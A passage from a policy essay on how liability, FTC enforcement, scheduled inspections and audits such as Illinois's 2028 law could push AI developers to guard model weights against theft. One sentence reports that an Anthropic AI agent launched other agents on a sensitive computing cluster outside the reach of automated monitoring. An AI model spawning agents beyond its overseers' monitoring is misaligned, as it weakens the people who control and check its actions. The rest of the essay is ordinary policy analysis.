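The chance of escaping a lawsuit is the most serious problem. An example in Shavell's book shows how quickly it can remove the incentive to take care. An accident costs 100. With no precautions its probability is 15%, spending 3 on precautions lowers it to 10%, and spending 6 lowers it to 8%. If the company pays for every accident, its total expected cost is 15, 13 or 14, so it spends 3, which is also best for society. If it pays for only half of its accidents, its expected cost is 7.5, 8 or 10, so it does best to take no precautions.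 Spending 3 is worthwhile only if the company has to pay for more than 60% of accidents. In the earlier example of stolen weights, it had to pay for 3.75% of thefts.

Shavell's 1983 paper cites health and environmental risks as cases where companies may escape suit because the harm is hard to trace to its source. Harm from stolen weights could be even harder to trace, because someone hurt in a cyberattack would have to learn that the attacker had used a particular model and that the copy was stolen.

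Penalties after the fact appear cheaper to run, because a regulator that waits for harm only has to examine the companies where something has gone wrong. Shavell calls this an intrinsic advantage in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The FTC, with a few dozen people working on privacy and security, benefits from it. But if most thefts stay secret, the FTC saves money partly by missing cases it ought to examine. Checking a few developers would also cost far less than checking every company that holds personal data.

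Two of the four conditions clearly favour rules set beforehand, and the other two favour liability less than they usually do. Shavell concluded that using both together is often best, because the threat of liability makes the riskier companies do more than the rules require, so the government can set the rules somewhat lower. But when companies hardly ever pay, adding liability makes no difference in Shavell's model, and the rules have to be as strict as if they stood alone. A government that set a modest standard for protecting weights and counted on the FTC to encourage more would probably be disappointed.

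### The cost of looking for a theft

Breach-triggered enforcement can also discourage a developer from looking for intruders. Suppose the $200 million of controls in the example, which cut the chance of theft from 30% to 10%, include better monitoring that raises the chance of noticing a theft from 30% to 90%. The chance of a detected theft is then 9% both without the controls (30% × 30%) and with them (10% × 90%). The developer has prevented two thirds of thefts but is just as likely to pay a penalty. No fine, however large, would make these controls worth buying unless the FTC gave the developer credit for them when deciding whether its security was reasonable.

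Uber's concealment of its 2016 breach shows how strong the motive to keep quiet can be. The FTC was already investigating a 2014 breach in which a hacker had used a login key found in publicly posted code to download data about drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had given FTC staff a presentation and testified about the company's encryption. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), hackers then got in by much the same method and took unencrypted data, including about 600,000 names and driver's licence numbers. Sullivan's team recognised that the news would "play very badly" after what Uber had told the FTC.

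Uber disguised its $100,000 payment to the hackers as a bug bounty, a reward normally paid to researchers who report flaws, and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Sullivan later approved statements to the FTC that the stored data was encrypted. When Uber got a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. The chief executive learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

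The FTC's penalty for Uber's concealment was surprisingly light. The agency withdrew its proposed settlement and wrote a stricter one that required Uber to report certain future incidents and hand over every outside audit of its privacy programme, not just the first. According to the law firm Mintz (2018), Uber paid the FTC no fine, because the concealment came before any order was final. It did pay the states $148 million. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that Sullivan got three years' probation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, according to MLex.

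Uber hid a breach it knew about, but Sullivan's conviction may also affect whether companies look for breaches. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew of the hackers' felony and concealed it, and that he intentionally tried to obstruct the FTC's investigation. A security chief who never learns of a theft can commit neither crime, except perhaps by deliberately ignoring strong signs of one. The case therefore makes it riskier to hide a known theft without making it riskier to have weak monitoring. This is probably still good for the public, since most security chiefs want to catch intruders and now have a strong personal reason not to help hide what they find.

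### What lawyers keep out of writing

A company can also investigate a breach without writing down much that a regulator could later read. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. American companies usually put a lawyer in charge after a breach, partly because courts may then treat the investigators' work as confidential. About half of the 23 lawyers said they normally told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it "would have to document all the screw ups".

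The lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators propose nine improvements and the company makes three, a later plaintiff can point to the other six. Several investigators said they had learned not to suggest tests beyond those the lawyer had ordered. This practice comes closest to a reason not to look, because an investigator hired to examine one server may see signs of a problem elsewhere and not pursue them. Sending every message through a lawyer also takes time, during which some digital evidence can disappear.

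Some lawyers also tone down security assessments written before a breach. One described receiving a terrible assessment and telling the consultants to keep it in draft. FTC staff routinely ask companies for these assessments. If an AI developer's lawyers toned theirs down, a finding that a state could copy the weights undetected might reach the FTC as a note about opportunities to improve monitoring.

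The study is better evidence about what companies write down than about whether they look for security problems. Most interviewees thought the risk of companies avoiding security work before a breach was more theoretical than real, because preventing breaches is worth much more than avoiding an awkward document. They may have been right about ordinary companies, though some of the lawyers disagreed, and lawyers have an interest in thinking their advice does little harm. The study also left out in-house lawyers. Lawyers are probably under no less pressure to avoid creating breach documents now, since Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* notes that recent court decisions have made these documents harder to keep confidential.

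Schwarcz and colleagues propose to protect the confidentiality of breach investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them. In return, companies would have to disclose specific technical evidence. For stolen weights, that evidence could include which systems the intruder reached and how much data left them. Investigators could then write frankly, and a regulator would still get the facts it needed. But the proposal would help only after somebody had noticed the theft.

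### Penalties for poor monitoring

The FTC does treat poor monitoring as a failure in its own right, as it did with InfoTrax, which learned of its breach when a disk filled up. It also charged Uber with falsely claiming that it closely monitored employees' access to customer data. The revised Uber order covers detecting attacks as well as preventing them, according to Hunton's *FTC Revises Its Security Settlement with Uber*. A company that chooses not to look for breaches should therefore expect to do worse if the FTC investigates.

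But the FTC normally investigates only after a problem has come to light, and poor monitoring makes that less likely. Suppose a developer in the example scraps much of its monitoring, so that its chance of noticing a theft falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the FTC is then certain to win any case it investigates. The chance of a penalty after a theft is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 2.5%, down from 3.75%. The reply is much stronger when the developer has promised customers good monitoring, because a deception case doesn't depend on a theft.

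### What a theft costs the developer

The weights are a developer's most valuable asset, which gives it a stronger reason to guard them than the threat of a fine does. In the example, the controls prevent a theft 20% of the time, so a developer that expected to lose more than $1 billion from a theft would buy them even if the FTC did not exist. A 3.75% chance of a $5 billion fine adds less than $190 million to the expected cost of a theft. Good monitoring also pays for itself if it catches an intruder before the copying is finished. Developers have adopted limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access without any FTC case over weights, probably in large part out of commercial self-interest.

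The developer loses less than it first appears, though, because it keeps the original weights and so does not lose what it spent on training. It loses money if the thief helps a competitor, or if customers and investors find out and lose confidence. A spy agency that runs the model for its own analysts takes no customers, and if nobody notices the theft, the developer's reputation doesn't suffer. The thefts that escape FTC enforcement therefore tend to be the ones that cost the developer least. Even when a stolen model reaches a competitor, the damage may not last long, because the developer will soon have a better model to sell.

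The public's loss does not shrink when a theft goes undetected. A foreign government can use the model for hacking or weapons research whether or not anyone knows it has a copy, and secrecy may increase the harm because nobody prepares for it. Most of that harm falls on people with no connection to the developer. Customers are unlikely to supply the missing incentive by paying more for a well-guarded model, since they can't see how well the developer guards it.

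Nobody has a reliable estimate of either loss, but another invented example shows how much the gap between them could matter. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $20 billion. Controls that cut the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points are then worth $100 million to the developer and $4.1 billion to society. If they cost $200 million, the developer would turn down controls worth about 20 times their price. It would buy them voluntarily only if its own loss were at least $1 billion, and with a loss of that size it would still refuse to pay more than $200 million, although society would gain from spending far more.

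The leading developers' security might stop criminals but not determined state attackers. Weak incentives could explain this, but so could technical limits, since RAND judged in 2024 that its highest security level was not yet achievable. But some of the safeguards that do exist, such as isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data, make research slower and less convenient. A developer that adopts them before its competitors do is slowed down every day, even if no spy ever tries to steal its weights.

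## Inspections that do not wait for a breach

A developer that tightens its security before its rivals do may fall behind them, but a rule requiring every leading developer to do so would slow them all down together. Scheduled inspections, which take place even if nobody suspects a problem, are one way to enforce such a rule. The inspector checks whether a control is in place and works, rather than whether someone has stolen the weights.

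An inspector can check a developer's controls on any working day, even if only the thief knows about a theft. For example, the inspector could look up the limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, then try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights, time the transfer, and see whether the security staff noticed. The transfer test is needed because a control can exist and still fail. When one of Anthropic's AI agents launched others on a sensitive computing cluster, the company's automated monitoring did not cover the new agents.

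### How inspections change the penalty

In the invented example, $200 million of controls cut the chance of a theft from 30% to 10%. Only 3.75% of thefts led to a penalty, so the controls lowered the developer's chance of paying one from 1.125% to 0.375%. The penalty had to be about $26.7 billion for that reduction to be worth $200 million.

Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding that the controls are missing, whether or not a theft occurs, and never fault a developer that has them. Buying the controls then lowers the chance of a penalty by 50 percentage points, so a penalty of $400 million is enough to justify their $200 million cost ($200 million ÷ 0.5).

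| What leads to the penalty | Chance of paying without the controls | Chance of paying with them | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theft that comes to light | 1.125% | 0.375% | $26.7 billion |
| An inspection that finds missing controls half the time | 50% | 0% | $400 million |
| The same, but it wrongly faults a good developer 10% of the time | 50% | 10% | $500 million |
| An inspection that finds missing controls a tenth of the time | 10% | 0% | $2 billion |

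Even the poor inspector in the last row does much better than waiting for a theft to be discovered. Inspections also remove a developer's incentive not to look for intruders, because an inspector would count better monitoring in the developer's favour.

### RAND's models for AI developers

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American regimes that make private organisations follow security standards. The regimes cover nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, contractors with classified information, and defence contractors with other sensitive information. The report also draws on an eighth, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies.

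They concluded that a regime needs four elements, and that companies comply less when one is weak:

- An overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise. The office that enforces the health privacy law HIPAA lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose.
- Clear security requirements. The government went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.
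- A way to verify compliance, such as audits, reports or automated scans.
- Enforcement, through fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or bad publicity. Some electricity companies did not fully follow their industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress made it possible to penalise them.

The evidence on verification is the most relevant to AI, because outsiders mostly have to take developers' word for their security. The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own compliance. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found missing multifactor login and poor handling of vulnerabilities, among other problems. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract. The health department had a similar experience when it began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves.

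Mitch and colleagues then outlined four approaches for AI and rated each one. The ratings are informed judgements, because too little is public about companies' security to show which existing regime protects best.

| Approach | What it rests on | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new act of Congress | High | High | High |
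| Authorisation for federal use | Federal purchasing rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An agreement among developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

Under the government-enforced approach, Congress would give the job to an institute in the Commerce Department, built from the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers would register their models, and the strictest duties would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For those models, the process would run as follows:

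1. The developer assesses the weaknesses in its systems, staffing and supply chain, and submits a security plan.
2. The institute reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it.
3. Inspectors visit the developer's sites, interview employees and executives, and compare what they see with the plan.
4. Government hackers from the NSA or CISA try to break in.
5. The developer gets a deadline to fix any problems, such as 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones.
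6. If it misses the deadline, the institute can fine it, name it publicly, or halt training or deployment in severe cases.

Developers would also have to report serious security incidents, including data theft, within 72 hours. Unlike the reporting duties in the state AI laws, this one would not depend on an injury, so it would cover a theft of weights.

The suggested fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. At that rate, a fine would reach the $400 million in the example after 78 days. But the researchers also suggest a cap of around 2% of annual revenue, so only a company with at least $20 billion in revenue could face a $400 million fine.

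A developer that fixed its problems on time would pay no fine, so it could save money by waiting until an inspector caught it. But if each inspection had a 50% chance of detecting that controls were missing, three inspections would have an 87.5% chance of detecting it at least once. Once caught, the developer would have to install the controls. Existing regimes work much the same way, since they seldom impose penalties and usually let companies correct their failures first.

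The researchers expect this approach to be the most expensive for industry. It could slow developers down, help competitors in countries without similar rules, and keep small companies out of the market. Small defence contractors already complain that security rules make federal work too expensive for them. The objection about small companies is weak for the strictest tier, because anyone who can pay to train such a model can probably also pay for an inspection. The worry about speed is more serious, particularly if China has no equivalent rules, though a developer that loses its weights to China also loses some of its lead.

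Even this approach is designed to reach only roughly SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale, so it might not stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The computing threshold may also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from less computing power, so a leading model could fall below it.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, tests plants' security by staging mock attacks. It defines the kind of attacker that plants must be able to defeat, including their equipment and tactics. It tests each plant against such an attacker every three years, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*.

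Inspectors begin by walking around the site and learning how many guards it has and where they would stand. They use a mock-up of the plant to play through possible attacks. Active-duty members of the military's Special Operations Command then help them design scenarios that exploit the plant's likely weaknesses.

A mock attack force carries out the scenarios. It tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that the loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. One group of guards fights back with simulated weapons while another protects the real plant. Two facilities that process material such as highly enriched uranium must also defend against theft. If the exercise reveals a serious weakness, the plant adds temporary protection where necessary while it works on a lasting fix.

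In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 of these inspections, which included 33 exercises. The defence was effective in 30 exercises and ineffective in two. In the other one, the attackers "destroyed" some but not all of the equipment they needed to destroy. Between 2018 and 2025 the defence was ineffective in eight exercises, and the NRC learned of these failures without a real attack.

It rated the resulting findings as having "very low" security significance, which is surprising for a failed defence. Outsiders can't judge the rating because the details are secret. The high success rate could mean either that plants are well defended or that they have learned to pass the test.

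The plants did worse on computer security, although nearly all their problems were minor. Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear power plants in 2025, even though the NRC has inspected this area regularly since 2022. Nobody inspects AI developers this way, so they may well have more problems to find.

A similar exercise for an AI developer could start with testers already inside the network, as if they had stolen an employee's login. They would try to copy a dummy file out of the systems that hold the weights. This would measure how likely the developer is to notice a theft, which outsiders otherwise have to guess. But real spies can spend a year inside a network, so a developer that catches a test team in three weeks might still miss a more patient intruder.

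An inspection programme that prevents incidents can easily come to look unnecessary. The nuclear programme is about to become less demanding. After the 2026–2028 round, the NRC plans to stop running the exercises and instead watch each plant run a single exercise of its own, as part of a wider effort to streamline oversight and reduce the burden on plants. The chemical plant regime's legal authority expired altogether in 2023, which left CISA unable to enforce it.

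### The assessments under FTC orders

The FTC already relies on a kind of scheduled inspection. Its security orders usually require an outside assessment every two years, and its experience suggests that these assessments achieve little if the company being assessed has too much control over them.

The best-known example is Facebook, now Meta, which came under an FTC privacy order in 2012 and hired the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, a company under such an order could choose the assessor's standard and change it for the next assessment, as Facebook did. The assessor needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions.

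PwC was still passing Facebook in its assessments in 2018, according to Radical Compliance's *FTC Warns on Data Security Orders*. The next year Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating its FTC order. That case concerned privacy failures, not a hack, but Facebook was also breached during the years it was being assessed. In September 2018 it announced that attackers had exploited a flaw in its code to steal login tokens, and it later said the attack had affected about 30 million accounts.

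An FTC commissioner criticised this monitoring system in a statement published with the FTC's *Stryker and Wright Medical; Analysis of Consent Orders To Aid Public Comment* (2020). The accused company normally proposes its own monitor, subject to FTC approval. The monitor's firm may also hope to win other business from companies like the one it is checking. The commissioner could not identify any recent case of a monitor finding a serious violation that led to a penalty. If that is right, the FTC was still relying on outside news to catch violations by companies it already supervised.

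By then the FTC had begun to tighten its security orders. According to WilmerHale's *New FTC Data Security Order Shows Trend in Increased Accountability* (2019), an order proposed that year required the assessor to support its conclusions with specific evidence, which could come from sampling, interviews or documents. The FTC could approve or reject the assessor for each two-year period. Fenwick's *FTC toughening stance on data security* says assessors must now judge how well the company's security programme works and identify its gaps, and the company must not mislead them. Assessors must also give the FTC the documents behind their conclusions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020).

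The FTC's orders now name particular safeguards. In an explanation reposted as *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), the agency argues that this makes the orders easier to enforce. Naming safeguards also gives the assessor something definite to check. These changes are sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether assessors now catch more problems, because companies don't normally publish the full assessments.

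For model weights, the bigger problem is that the assessments bind only companies already under an FTC order, so an AI developer with no earlier FTC case has no assessor. Even at Google or Meta, which are under privacy orders, an assessor could examine how the company stores users' messages without checking who can copy its models. A future order against an AI developer could cover the weights, but the FTC would first need a case against the company. Section 6(b) lets the FTC question developers without a case, but does not let it test their systems.

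### The Illinois audits due from 2028

Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, even if nobody has accused them of wrongdoing. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as RAND's strictest tier. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California and New York have no such audit requirement.

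The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Each developer must publish a framework, including how it secures unreleased weights against outsiders and its own staff. The text passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires the developer to follow that framework but sets no minimum level of protection for weights. A developer that promised to stop only criminals could therefore pass every audit while foreign governments could still steal its weights.

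Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions give the state no veto over the choice. The FTC has more control over assessors under its own orders.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The law does not expressly require a test of the defences, such as an attempted break-in, so an auditor might rely mainly on documents and interviews. How rigorous the audits are will depend largely on what becomes normal practice in the first few years.

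The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain any significant departures from the law's requirements, and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The attorney general could presumably demand that copy during an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate, and audits are supposed to remove that need.

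The fines are also small. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the invented example, a 50% chance of a $3 million fine costs the developer an average of $1.5 million, while the controls cost $200 million. The audits will have to work mainly by embarrassing developers or worrying their customers, and redactions will weaken both.

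Other governments could improve on this approach. DLA Piper reports that Congress is also considering independent audits, in a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. A developer could comply with the Illinois law by meeting federal rules that the state considers at least as strict.

### What an inspection can miss

The retailer Target passed an audit under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before hackers began stealing its customers' card numbers. Mitch and colleagues recount that independent tests found some of the scanning tools used to check compliance with the standard did not reliably detect known vulnerabilities. Some companies received certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses.

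A state attacker is likely to expose gaps that an inspection misses. An auditor works through a list of controls in a few weeks, while a spy agency can spend months looking for one weakness that isn't on the list. The developer may also open a new data centre after the audit, which the audit won't have covered. Inspections can make a theft less likely and easier to notice, but they can't establish that no theft has happened. Even if an audit finds excellent controls today, someone may have copied the weights last year.

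Inspectors also need access to a company's internal systems. When outside reviewers gave Anthropic a poor security rating, the company could object that they had no such access. But giving outsiders access is also a risk, because a spy could recruit an inspector or steal an inspector's login.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this danger for the outside groups that test AI models. Their paper for the British defence think tank RUSI drew on 39 experts and had support from Google. They found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They recommended giving evaluators only the access each test requires, and only for a limited time.

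The paper does not cover government regulators, but the same precautions would suit a security inspector. Inspections should also be easier to do safely than some model tests, because an inspector can check who is able to copy the weights without having a copy.

Publishing a full report on a developer's weaknesses would help intruders, but if nobody outside the company reads it, a careless auditor can pass a developer with poor security for years. The NRC strikes a reasonable compromise by publishing the number and severity of findings, withholding the details from the public, and giving Congress a classified version. AI regulators could do the same and also publish how long developers took to fix each problem.

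### Certified audit results

Inspections could also give the FTC the kind of case it is best at bringing, one over a false statement. After each audit, a senior executive would sign a certificate stating which controls the auditor had tested, which had failed, and which the company had since fixed. If the certificate was false, the FTC or a state could bring a case against the company without knowing of a theft.

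Most of the pieces of such an inspection system already exist. Since 2019 the FTC's security orders have required a senior officer to certify compliance every year, a requirement that Consumer Finance Monitor traces to New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies. Illinois will require the lead auditor's signature. It also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith.

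The certificate would have to make specific claims that the FTC can check, such as that no more than 100 kilobytes per second can leave the systems that store the weights, and that the company keeps those systems' network logs for two years. A vague promise like "We maintain strong security" would be hard to disprove. Publishing the certificate and including it in sales documents for businesses would also help, because a deception case requires a claim that matters to customers. If the certificate went only to a state office, the state could enforce it more easily than the FTC could.

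Someone would still have to discover the lie, and that might be the next year's auditor or a government team that tried to break in. A company engineer would also be more likely to catch it than today, because the certificate would state what the company had promised. For example, an engineer who knew that the company deleted its logs after 90 days could see that its claim to keep them for two years was false.

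Congress would also need to set a serious penalty, since a first violation of Section 5 normally carries no fine. It could treat a false certificate as a breach of an FTC rule, but the penalty for a false claim that lasted a year would be about $19 million, and it would take 21 such claims to reach the $400 million in the example. A larger penalty, perhaps tied to the developer's revenue, would work better.

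Finally, a developer could answer honestly that it lacked an important control. The FTC could not accuse it of deception, and would still have difficulty showing the likely consumer injury needed for an unfairness case. Congress or a state would therefore have to require the control itself and set a deadline for fixing any failure the auditor found. The developer would then have to install the control, admit that it was breaking the law, or have an executive sign a false statement.
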